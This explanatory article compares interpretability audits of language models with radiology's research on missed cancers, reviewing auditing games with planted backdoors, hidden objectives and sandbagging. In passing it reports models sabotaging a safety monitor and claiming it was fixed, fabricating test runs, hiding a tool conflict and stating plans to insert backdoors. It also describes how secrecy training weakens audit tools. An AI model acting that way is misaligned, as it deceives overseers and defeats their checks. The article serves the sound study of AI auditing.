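# Human error in interpretability audits: what radiology's evidence on missed findings predicts

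## What is an interpretability audit, and what does it share with reading an X-ray?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. People design the training procedure, but they do not choose what the model learns, and nobody can simply read what it learned from the numbers. An interpretability audit is a search of a model's internals, by people or with their help, for problems that ordinary use would not reveal. One such problem is a backdoor, which is a behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Auditors also look for deceptive habits and for hidden objectives, which are goals that a model pursues consistently but does not disclose when asked.

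Testing a model's behaviour takes less work than examining its internals, and developers do a great deal of it. But a model with a backdoor passes every test that lacks the trigger. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that behavioural safety measures also fail against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training for the wrong reasons. Auditors therefore examine the model's internals, using a display that somebody has to interpret. Radiology is a useful comparison because radiologists have studied for more than sixty years why trained people miss abnormalities that are visible on the image, while research on people who audit AI models is recent and limited.

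### Activations and features

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. An auditor can't learn much by inspecting activations one by one, because a single unit of the network usually takes part in many unrelated computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) attribute this partly to models representing more concepts than they have units.

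A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list in a more readable form. It takes an activation vector h and approximates it as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is a strength that is either zero or positive, and b is a constant. Training aims to bring the sum close to h while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. The resulting directions are the features, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as text about a certain topic. The autoencoders in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) have about 65,000 features each, with around 160 (0.25%) active at a typical token. Lindsey and colleagues used a related network with 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The sum never matches h exactly, and every display that relies on features leaves out the difference.

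### What appears on the screen

The basic display is a list of active features, strongest first, which needs heavy trimming before anyone can use it. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing audit methods, describes one way to trim it. The researchers ran a model on 50 fixed prompts, recorded the activations at layer 50, and kept the 50 strongest features at every token, so a 20-token prompt would yield 1,000 entries. They then used a language model to discard features that looked low-level or grammatical and to score whether the features at each token formed a coherent cluster, and they dropped tokens that scored below 0.4. The list was read by an AI agent, but a human would need the same trimming. Each step is sensible, but each can remove an important entry before the reader sees the list.

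Another way to shorten the list is to compare a model before and after a problematic round of training and keep the features whose activity changed most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe this method, from their earlier work at OpenAI, in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. The method requires a "before" model that the auditor trusts.

When auditors click on a feature's entry, they see a short name and a set of example texts, usually those that activate the feature most strongly, with the activating words highlighted. Another language model usually writes the name after looking at such examples. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats the name only as a hypothesis to test with new examples, altered prompts and interventions on the model. The strongest examples can also mislead, because a feature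 that looks coherent at the top of its activation range can be much vaguer lower down. For that reason, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) draws examples from every tenth of the range.

In an attribution graph, the nodes are features and the edges are estimates of how much one feature influences another on a given prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which activate features that promote the word "Austin". Researchers prune these graphs and group the nodes by hand. Because the graph describes a simplified stand-in for the model, they also suppress a group of features in the real model and check whether the output changes as expected from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about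 a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The newest displays are in plain language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation h and writes a short text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce h from z alone. Training rewards the pair for minimising the squared distance between h and the reconstruction, and the finished tools recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. This reward doesn't require the text to be true or readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training both copies on summaries, but false details remain common. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers advise reading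 for themes and trusting a specific claim more when it recurs over several tokens.

An activation oracle is instead a language model trained to answer ordinary-language questions about an activation (Karvonen and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to judge whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, and repeats the question with the two words swapped in case their order affects the answer. A question can suggest its own answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording moved their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent either way.

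### A short session

Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately given a hidden objective. Its training data included an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit many of these biases and not to disclose this. An audit session on this model could run as follows.

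The auditor asks the model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, and it answers "Chocolate". This is odd enough to investigate, so the auditor looks at the features active just before the answer. Most relate to food, questions or the format of a chat. Lindsey and colleagues call such features "boring" and say they make up a large fraction of those active on any prompt. Mixed in with these is a feature whose example texts all discuss the biases of reward models.

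The auditor now has to decide whether to investigate. The feature's activity is suspicious because soup has nothing to do with reward models, but features do become active for incidental reasons, and an auditor who investigates every such case will not finish. The auditor could close the entry in a second, while following it up requires an experiment. In this case the experiment is worthwhile. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in 100 out of 100 short exchanges in chat format, but in only 1 out of 100 when they presented the same questions without the format. Suppressing this and related features changed the soup answer to "vegetables".

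The auditor then has to decide whether to stop or go on. There are more entries on the list, more tokens in the answer and any number of other inputs to check, and nothing on the screen shows when the search is complete. This session is also easier than a real audit would be, because Lindsey and colleagues knew what kind of objective the model had. The next section covers how auditors fare without that knowledge.

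### What a hidden problem would look like

A backdoor should appear as one or more features that stay near zero on ordinary inputs and jump when the trigger is present. An auditor who never tries the trigger may therefore get a display with no sign of the backdoor, however carefully they read it. Feature names can also suggest a backdoor that isn't there. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists "rootkit/backdoor" and "avoiding suspicion" among the names. The first presumably responds to code or text about backdoors, so its activity in a conversation on computer security is little evidence that the model has one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a model may be unable to verbalise its own trigger, in which case a display in words could miss it too.

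The sign of a deceptive habit is a mismatch between a model's internal state and its output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a clear case. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the new strategy won decisively "in my runs", though there had been no runs. The natural language autoencoder's explanations at those tokens described an invented experiment. Other cases are harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 once worked out a sum as 491, received 492 from a rigged calculation tool, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception at the token where the model gave the answer, but not at the tokens leading up to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A less careful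 reader could have concluded from the same explanations that the deception was planned.

A hidden objective may look like the reward-model feature above, which is active in every chat. An auditor could easily miss it, because auditors have learnt to skip most features that are always active.

Interpretability tools can also show suspicious results for models that are doing nothing wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studies models that deliberately underperform on tests. When its researchers examined an unmodified Llama model taking such tests, the most active feature concerned an assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request, although the model wasn't refusing anything. The researchers acknowledge that auditors might have taken this as evidence of sandbagging if they had seen it in a suspect model.

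### Who does the reading in 2026

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) mapped the existing interfaces to model internals and found that most serve expert auditors and few serve lay people. But the experts no longer read everything themselves. For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic started from transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. An investigator built on Claude used a natural language autoencoder to look for places in these transcripts where the model's internal state differed from what it had written. Claude then sorted the findings into clusters, which people reviewed.

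One reason is that the autoencoder writes about 500 tokens of explanation for every activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover all of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so they sample, which causes additional misses. In a test scenario that gave Opus 4.6 the opportunity to blackmail an engineer, they read the explanations at 50 random tokens per response. The explanations revealed awareness of being tested less often than the model's visible text did, apparently because the remark about being tested was short and the sampled tokens mostly fell elsewhere.

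### The radiologist's task

Screening mammography takes X-ray images of the breasts of women who have no symptoms. A radiologist looks at each set for as long as they choose and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Cancer is rare, with about three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. The signs are often faint or ambiguous. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) cites false-negative rates of 20 to 30 per cent and notes that when a radiologist does find a cancer, it is often visible in retrospect on the previous examination.

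In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 6.3 per cent of 22,673 examinations went to a conference because at least one of two radiologists had noticed something. The conference recalled 3.1 per cent of all the women, which led to the detection of 115 cancers. Another 15 were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clean screening result and before the next screening.

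An auditor with a feature list does a similar job to a radiologist reading an X-ray. Both look at an indirect picture of something they cannot see. Most of what they look at is harmless, though a good part of it looks odd, and they decide for themselves when to stop looking. Recalling a patient corresponds to the auditor's decision to run an experiment, and the biopsy corresponds to the experiment's result. Unlike radiologists, auditors can also choose their own inputs. A later section weighs this and other differences.

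The least settled part of the comparison is what to count as a case. In screening, a case is one woman's examination. In an audit, it might be a feature, a transcript or a whole model, and the share of cases that contain a target depends heavily on that choice, as well as on the target. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's November system card, which found internal signs of test awareness connected to something the model did in 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. That target is common when each transcript is a case. Backdoors and hidden objectives are presumably much rarer, though nobody has a count for models in use.

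### Counting hits and misses

Every decision to report or to pass has four possible outcomes. The screening examinations in *Mammographic Assessment of a Geographically Defined Population at a Mastology Referral Hospital*, from São Paulo, divided like this:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as suspicious | 22 (hits) | 104 (false alarms) |
| Passed as clean | 3 (misses) | 6,666 (correct passes) |
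| Total | 25 | 6,770 |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the reader reports, in this case 22 of 25, or 88 per cent. With so few cancers, one more miss would have lowered it by four points. Specificity is the share of clean cases that the reader correctly calls clean, in this case 6,666 of 6,770, or 98.5 per cent. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain a target, in this case 25 of 6,795, or just under 0.4 per cent. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure when prevalence is this low. The readers in São Paulo were right in 98.4 per cent of cases, but someone who called every examination clean without looking at it would have been right in 99.6 per cent.

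Sensitivity alone does not tell us how good a reader is, because anyone can raise it by reporting more. Signal detection theory separates skill from willingness to report. It supposes that each case leaves the reader with some impression of suspiciousness, that these impressions follow a bell curve for clean cases and another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale, for cases with a target, and that the reader reports everything above a cut-off. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

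d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For São Paulo, z(0.88) is 1.18 and z(0.015) is about −2.16, which gives a d' of 3.3 and a c of 0.5. A positive c means the reader requires more evidence than a reader with a cut-off at the midpoint would.

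Suppose these readers became more reluctant to recall patients, so that c rose to 1 while d' stayed the same. Sensitivity would fall to about 75 per cent, so they would miss six cancers instead of three, while false alarms would drop from 104 to about 26. More training in what cancer looks like is the wrong remedy for misses caused by reluctance. It can be hard to tell a change in c from a change in d' in real data. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that accuracy improved as readers worked through a session, but could not rule out that they had become less willing to recall. A difference in d' is closer to what people mean by expertise. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, novices raised their d' with practice but still ended below the radiologists.

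All of these measures require knowing which cases contained a target. Screening programmes find this out by following women up after the examination. *Performance measures of 8,169,869 examinations in the National Breast Cancer Screening Program*, from Taiwan, counts a miss when a woman with a clean result is diagnosed with cancer within 12 months. Auditors of models have no such follow-up, so they cannot fill in their equivalent of the "Cancer" column unless somebody planted the problem beforehand.

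## What have human auditors found and missed in models with planted problems?

In an auditing game, a red team trains a model with a planted problem, and one or more blue teams audit it without knowing what the problem is. Only a few of these games have used human auditors. The auditors found a well-hidden problem within hours in some games, but in others they found nothing or overlooked evidence that was on their screens.

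### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented game. It used the model from the soup example above, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The red team taught the model about the 52 reward-model biases through synthetic documents but trained it to exploit only 47. It also exploited the other five, so it had learned a general objective, to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, rather than 47 separate habits.

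Three of the four blue teams had a large sample of the model's training data, as well as its weights, which allow an auditor to compute any activation. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of general text, and about one in 10,000 was a synthetic document about the biases. The organisers asked one of these three teams not to use sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts to the model and read its answers.

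Each team was to spend about a day on open-ended investigation. The organisers would then point out one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and allow up to two more days to explain it (one day for Team 4). A correct report had to trace the habit to the reward-model biases and list more than 90 per cent of them. Listing the biases was easy once a team knew that the model had learned about them, so Marks and colleagues recorded how long each team took to discover this.

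| Team | Access | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found the objective |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 | 31 | Found the objective |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Found the objective |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | More than 14 | More than 70 | Did not find it |

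Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is less representative than it looks, because it is the time of the fastest member of a larger group. Teams 1 and 2 started as a single team, but one auditor in New York solved the game before most of the others, in California, had woken up. The organisers then split the team so that the rest could continue.

This auditor was trying inputs that might activate features related to the model's faults. The second input was a sentence based on the game's instructions: "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The auditor worked through the strongest features at the final full stop and, after almost 200, reached one whose example texts were about biases in reward models. Those texts were the red team's synthetic documents. Marks and colleagues note that the feature would have appeared much sooner in the list for the word "behaviors".

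Team 2 took a longer route. They chatted with the model, catalogued its oddities, and found a feature that became active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film. They then inspected features with similar directions. One of these responded to text in angle brackets, and its examples included training transcripts with a tag for private reasoning. The red team had meant to delete these tags but had left them in 44 of about 70,000 transcripts. Team 2 used the tag in prefill attacks, writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting the model continue, which exposed more odd behaviours. Finally, they gave the model a list of everything they had noticed, and the eighth most active feature was about reward-model biases.

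Team 3 had the weights but only prompted the model and searched the data. Its most productive prefill was a fake private note that broke off after "I should remember not to mention". The auditors noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study among hundreds of continuations. They were about to search the training data for these terms when another search turned up the synthetic documents by chance. That search was for Carlos Mendoza, an invented name also used by the language model that wrote the documents.

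### Other human audits

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on five models. The researchers had trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic. These saboteurs were "overt", meaning that nobody had trained them to evade an audit. When one of them had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious patterns and reported that the service was fixed.

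An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, then scored and summarised them. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97 per cent chance of being one and each benign model less than 50 per cent. Bowman read transcripts but did not examine any model's internals, so the audit is evidence about how well a person can search a large amount of mostly irrelevant text. It provides little evidence about how well people read activation displays.

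In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by contrast, the blue team could not reliably distinguish models that underperformed on purpose from benign ones.

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched the largest human search, a public contest to find the backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by an entrant called zxsimon, reports that contestants had the complete weights, access to activations and a small model to practise on. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, tushard, relays the official results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two. The number of entrants isn't given, so a success rate can't be calculated.

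The trigger that three people found was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid. The board was drawn with the letter O and full stops, and few people would type one by chance. The model responded by working out the board's next state. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1* reports no success with prompts and activations, and partial success only with other methods that used the model's internals.

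### Evidence that auditors missed

Team 4 in the hidden-objective game came close several times. When it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. But the team never found the root cause, and it identified less than 15 per cent of the behaviours that followed from it. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many possible explanations to consider. Without the training data, for example, it could not rule out that the red team had trained each odd behaviour directly. The objective was still within reach, because the model describes the biases in detail when asked directly about the Oxford study, which Team 3 had learned of from the model's own text.

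Team 4 never reached the decisive evidence, but Team 3 reached some of it and failed to notice. When its auditors sampled text from the model with an empty prompt, a few of the long passages briefly mentioned reward-model biases. Marks and colleagues later repeated the procedure 500 times and found relevant information in 12 of the samples, or 2.4 per cent. Of all the incidents in these games, this one is closest to a cancer that is visible in retrospect on an earlier mammogram, because the auditors were looking for something odd and had it in plain English in their samples. But it is a single incident, reported in a footnote, so we can't infer from it how often auditors overlook evidence in front of them.

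Evidence can also be lost before it reaches a person. In the saboteur audit, the automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The automated auditor had almost always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but the overall summary left out their contents. Their scores also had little effect on averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful for choosing which transcripts to read.

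The benign models contributed to this failure because they behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases. The sabotage was blatant, with models deleting data and stating their intentions outright, but the benign models' own bad behavior made it hard to see in the averages. According to Treutlein and colleagues, the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

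Bowman didn't find everything either. When asked to continue the words "The next time I'm deployed", one of the saboteur models wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Nobody discovered this during the game, but it didn't affect the verdict because Bowman already had other evidence against the model.

### False leads

Two of the teams in the hidden-objective game noticed that the model treated 2025 as the current year, and spent time investigating why. It did so because many of the synthetic documents were set in that year, which had nothing to do with the model's behaviour. Some teams also noticed that the model kept adding atomic numbers and population figures in brackets, and searched these for coded messages. They had misinterpreted a real symptom of the hidden objective. The model added the figures because it had learned that reward models score them highly.

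The Jane Street contest produced many more false leads, and tushard documents several. The first large model normally wrote a login function that hashed passwords, a standard security measure. When the system prompt was "Current year: 2025.", it wrote a function that compared passwords in plain text. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and the effect disappeared when tushard removed the colon. This was not the backdoor that Jane Street had planted, although it looks very much like one.

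Activations made another false lead more convincing. tushard asked the second large model for haiku, using the format in which models call software tools. Requests for haiku about spring, rain or the ocean produced replies in a tool's format, while requests about autumn, winter or Paris produced ordinary haiku. The activations for "spring" and "autumn" also differed, which seemed to confirm the finding. But the first large model responded to the "spring" prompt in the same way, so tushard had not found a trigger specific to the second. The difference in activations was real, but activations differ somewhat between almost any two prompts.

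Jane Street reported other false positives, including jailbreak-like outputs and unexpected German text. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, one contestant, Kruger (2026), announced solutions to all three large models. This conflicts with the official result that nobody had fully identified the second or third. Contestants could learn afterwards that they were wrong, but an auditor who raises a false alarm about a model in use may never find out.

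### Did the displays help?

Marks and colleagues first thought Team 1's quick success showed that auditors can use features to find information that a model has learned but does not output. They then tried semantic search, which needs far fewer resources, on the same training data. A small separate model turns each document and a search phrase into vectors, and the search ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the phrase's. When the phrase was Team 1's sentence, one of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. An auditor could have read 20 documents in less time than it took to inspect almost 200 features.

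This undermines the original interpretation, because semantic search does not use the audited model. The features may have worked as an indirect way to search the training data for texts about AI systems that behave badly.

Features did have an advantage on other inputs. Semantic search usually failed when the researchers searched with an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe that included chocolate for no good reason, but the features active on such an example could still point to the biases. The researchers also recorded which features were active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, across 100 ordinary chats. Only 83 features were active there more than 90 per cent of the time, few enough for a person to read through easily, and two of those were about reward-model biases. But the researchers already knew the answer, and they admit that they thought of this method only after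 seeing one of the two features active at the marker. It is unclear whether a blind auditor would have looked there.

Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the solution, so later studies replaced them with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to success on this model. A single agent solved the game only 13 per cent of the time, partly because agents became fixated on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent.

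Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given natural language autoencoders did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is better evidence for displays than Team 1's result, because agents without the training data could not have searched it instead.

### Why correct evidence often doesn't help

*AuditBench* covers many more problems. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

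| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks, with many automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

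The three best tools each use a second language model to write a varied batch of prompts, and none of them examines the audited model's internals. Without the second model's prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

The effect of tools that use the model's internals depended on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour. They taught it with either documents describing the behaviour or conversations demonstrating it, then added weaker or stronger training in secrecy. With documents and weaker secrecy training, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With conversations and weaker secrecy training, the tools made almost no difference. After stronger secrecy training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points with both teaching methods.

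Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall, although they helped with some behaviours. For example, one group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in conversations about specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 investigations when it used ordinary chat on the model that was trained on documents and had weaker secrecy training. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a list of sparse autoencoder features, several of which concerned AI governance, and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles.

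The researchers also tested the tools separately from the agent by asking a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether a tool's output pointed to it. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. This is partly because evidence is much easier to recognise when you know the answer. A radiologist who looks back at an old image after a diagnosis has the same advantage.

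Agents also used their tools poorly. In two thirds of the investigations that allowed them to have the model continue raw text, they never did so. When they used prefill attacks, they often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Some tools drew agents away from approaches that would have worked. Agents that read summaries of Petri's transcripts sent the model about a third as many prompts as agents with only chat, and half of these agents used their prompts to follow up possible problems that Petri had flagged, such as a drive for self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time on these confessions.

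In other cases the agents had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The feature list included a good clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Another model became more and more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. The summaries described this behavior, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

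Human auditors made a similar mistake with the atomic numbers, so the gap probably isn't unique to AI agents. But it may be much larger or smaller for people, and *AuditBench* suggests that it could narrow as agents become more capable.

### Problems that nobody planted

In practice, auditors look for problems that nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation displays help to explain behaviour that arises naturally. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When the researchers' AI investigator changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

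The researchers collected many such cases and asked a second AI model to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. This model always saw the original conversation, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions, and this held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

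Karvonen and colleagues think planted problems are easier to see because they show up as something out of place, such as a feature about reward models in a conversation about soup. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, and a display is full of things from the prompt, so it stands out less. The tools' outputs nearly always described both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

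The test was strict in that the predictor, unlike a real auditor, could not run experiments on the model. It still suggests that auditing games make displays look more useful than they would be for problems that arose unintentionally.

### What the games cannot measure

These studies had very few auditors. The saboteur audit had only one, who correctly judged all five models, three saboteurs and two benign. An auditor who catches just 37 per cent of saboteurs would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all three, and one who wrongly accuses half of all benign models would clear both a quarter of the time. Marks and colleagues warn that four teams are too few to compare methods. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* gives no detection rates because a single blue team played the game once.

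Prevalence is a more serious problem for the comparison with radiology. The hidden-objective game had one model, and it contained a problem. So did all 56 models in AuditBench and all three large models in the Jane Street contest. Prevalence was 60 per cent in the saboteur audit, but it is well under 1 per cent in screening mammography. When every model has a problem, there are no clean models on which to count false alarms, so nobody can calculate specificity, d' or the criterion. AuditBench's scoring also does little to discourage false alarms, because an agent can guess wrong nine times and still succeed on its tenth guess.

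Targets were rare within the models. Only one training document in 10,000 was about the biases, and Team 1's auditor looked at almost 200 features to find one that mattered. But people in an auditing game have good reason to think that there is something to find, which helps them persist. The fastest auditor even took the winning input from the game's instructions. Team 1's auditor might not have looked at almost 200 features in the fiftieth model in a row if the first 49 had been clean. Experiments on other visual tasks suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which a later section examines.

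No published study appears to measure how often people miss rare targets on activation displays. The closest, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), is a field experiment on how people label rare cases and does not involve a model's internals.

Such a study would be laborious but possible. If auditors catch about 80 per cent of targets, researchers would need about 60 planted targets to estimate that figure to within ten percentage points. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, 60 targets would require 6,000 cases. Auditors would need 2,400 hours if each case were a whole model and they kept up Bowman's pace of five models in two hours, or 100 hours if each case were a single list of features that takes a minute to read.

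## How accurately do people read displays of what a model computes?

In controlled experiments, researchers have shown people a display of a model's workings and asked a question with a known answer, such as which of two images activates a unit more. These experiments address a narrower question than how often auditors miss rare targets. The older ones mostly used image classifiers, and only recent ones cover language models. Many had hundreds of participants, unlike auditing games, and most had either a known score for guessing or a comparison group that saw no display.

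### Predicting what activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people images that activate one unit of an image classifier strongly and others that activate it least. The participants then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The ten people in the main experiment were right 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs and 82 per cent when they were synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts to activate the unit as much as possible. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people, and accuracy fell to 73 per cent when participants saw only one strongly activating photograph as an example.

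These results are close to a best case, because the researchers made the task easy by taking the test photographs from the two extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with more than 1,900 online workers, 767 units and nine models. When the examples were photographs, accuracy at the extremes was about 80 per cent. For two of the models, they kept the same examples but took the test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped steeply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic examples it was close to chance. People's accuracy on a unit at the extremes did not reliably predict their accuracy on it at the lower percentiles.

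Zimmermann and colleagues found that the activations tailed off smoothly from a single peak, which suggests that the weaker images do not belong to a separate behaviour of the unit that the examples were never meant to explain. A reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether a display is working. When participants rated their confidence, confident answers were more often correct for almost all models with photographs, but for at most two models with synthetic images.

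### Reading feature labels

The standard way to test a feature's label, or short name, is to give the label to a language model and ask it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. A few recent studies have given people the same task.

In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators read a feature's label and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activated the feature. They picked the activating text for an average of 43.7 out of 50 features with the best labelling method, where guessing would give 25. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts judged whether features of a medical search model would be active on given passages. Their pooled ratings were right for 27 of 30 passages. All three errors were misses among the 15 passages that activated the feature, so sensitivity was 80 per cent, with no false alarms. But the researchers drew the features from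 the 60 with the best interpretability scores, and an auditor can't limit an audit to such features.

Other studies test whether a label seems reasonable, which is an easier standard to meet. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers judged whether each of 40 interpretations was plausible, without seeing the system's own scores. One agreed with the system on 38 of them and the other on 37. Auditors are most at risk from labels that are plausible but wrong.

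### A label that fits only the strongest examples

The drop that Zimmermann and colleagues found has a counterpart in the features of language models, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a feature is active in 4,000 excerpts from a large collection of text. The ten that activate it most strongly all describe someone lying, such as a suspect giving the police a false alibi or a dealer hiding a car's accident history. A language model given these ten excerpts labels the feature "lying and deception", and a human reader would probably agree. A more careful researcher sorts all 4,000 excerpts by activation strength, divides them into quarters, and reads 20 random excerpts from each.

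| Quarter, by strength of activation | Excerpts that fit the label | What most of the others contain |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 18 of 20 | Accusations of lying |
| Second | 9 of 20 | Denials |
| Third | 4 of 20 | Disputed figures and claims |
| Weakest | 1 of 20 | Words such as "allegedly" and "reportedly" |

The label fits all of the top ten but only 32 of the 80 sampled excerpts. Since the quarters are equal in size, it probably fits about 40 per cent of the feature's activations. "Statements whose truth is in question" would be a better label, though the researcher should test it on new excerpts because it is based on these.

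Suppose an auditor asks the model to summarise a libel case and sees that a feature labelled "lying and deception" is weakly active during the answer. The label suggests that the model is deceiving the user, but the feature is probably responding to the subject of the case. The auditor would waste time on a false lead, and after several of these might start to ignore the feature, even when it is strongly active because the model is being deceptive. Both mistakes would be less likely if the display showed examples in which the feature was about as active as it is in the current answer, instead of the examples that activate it most strongly.

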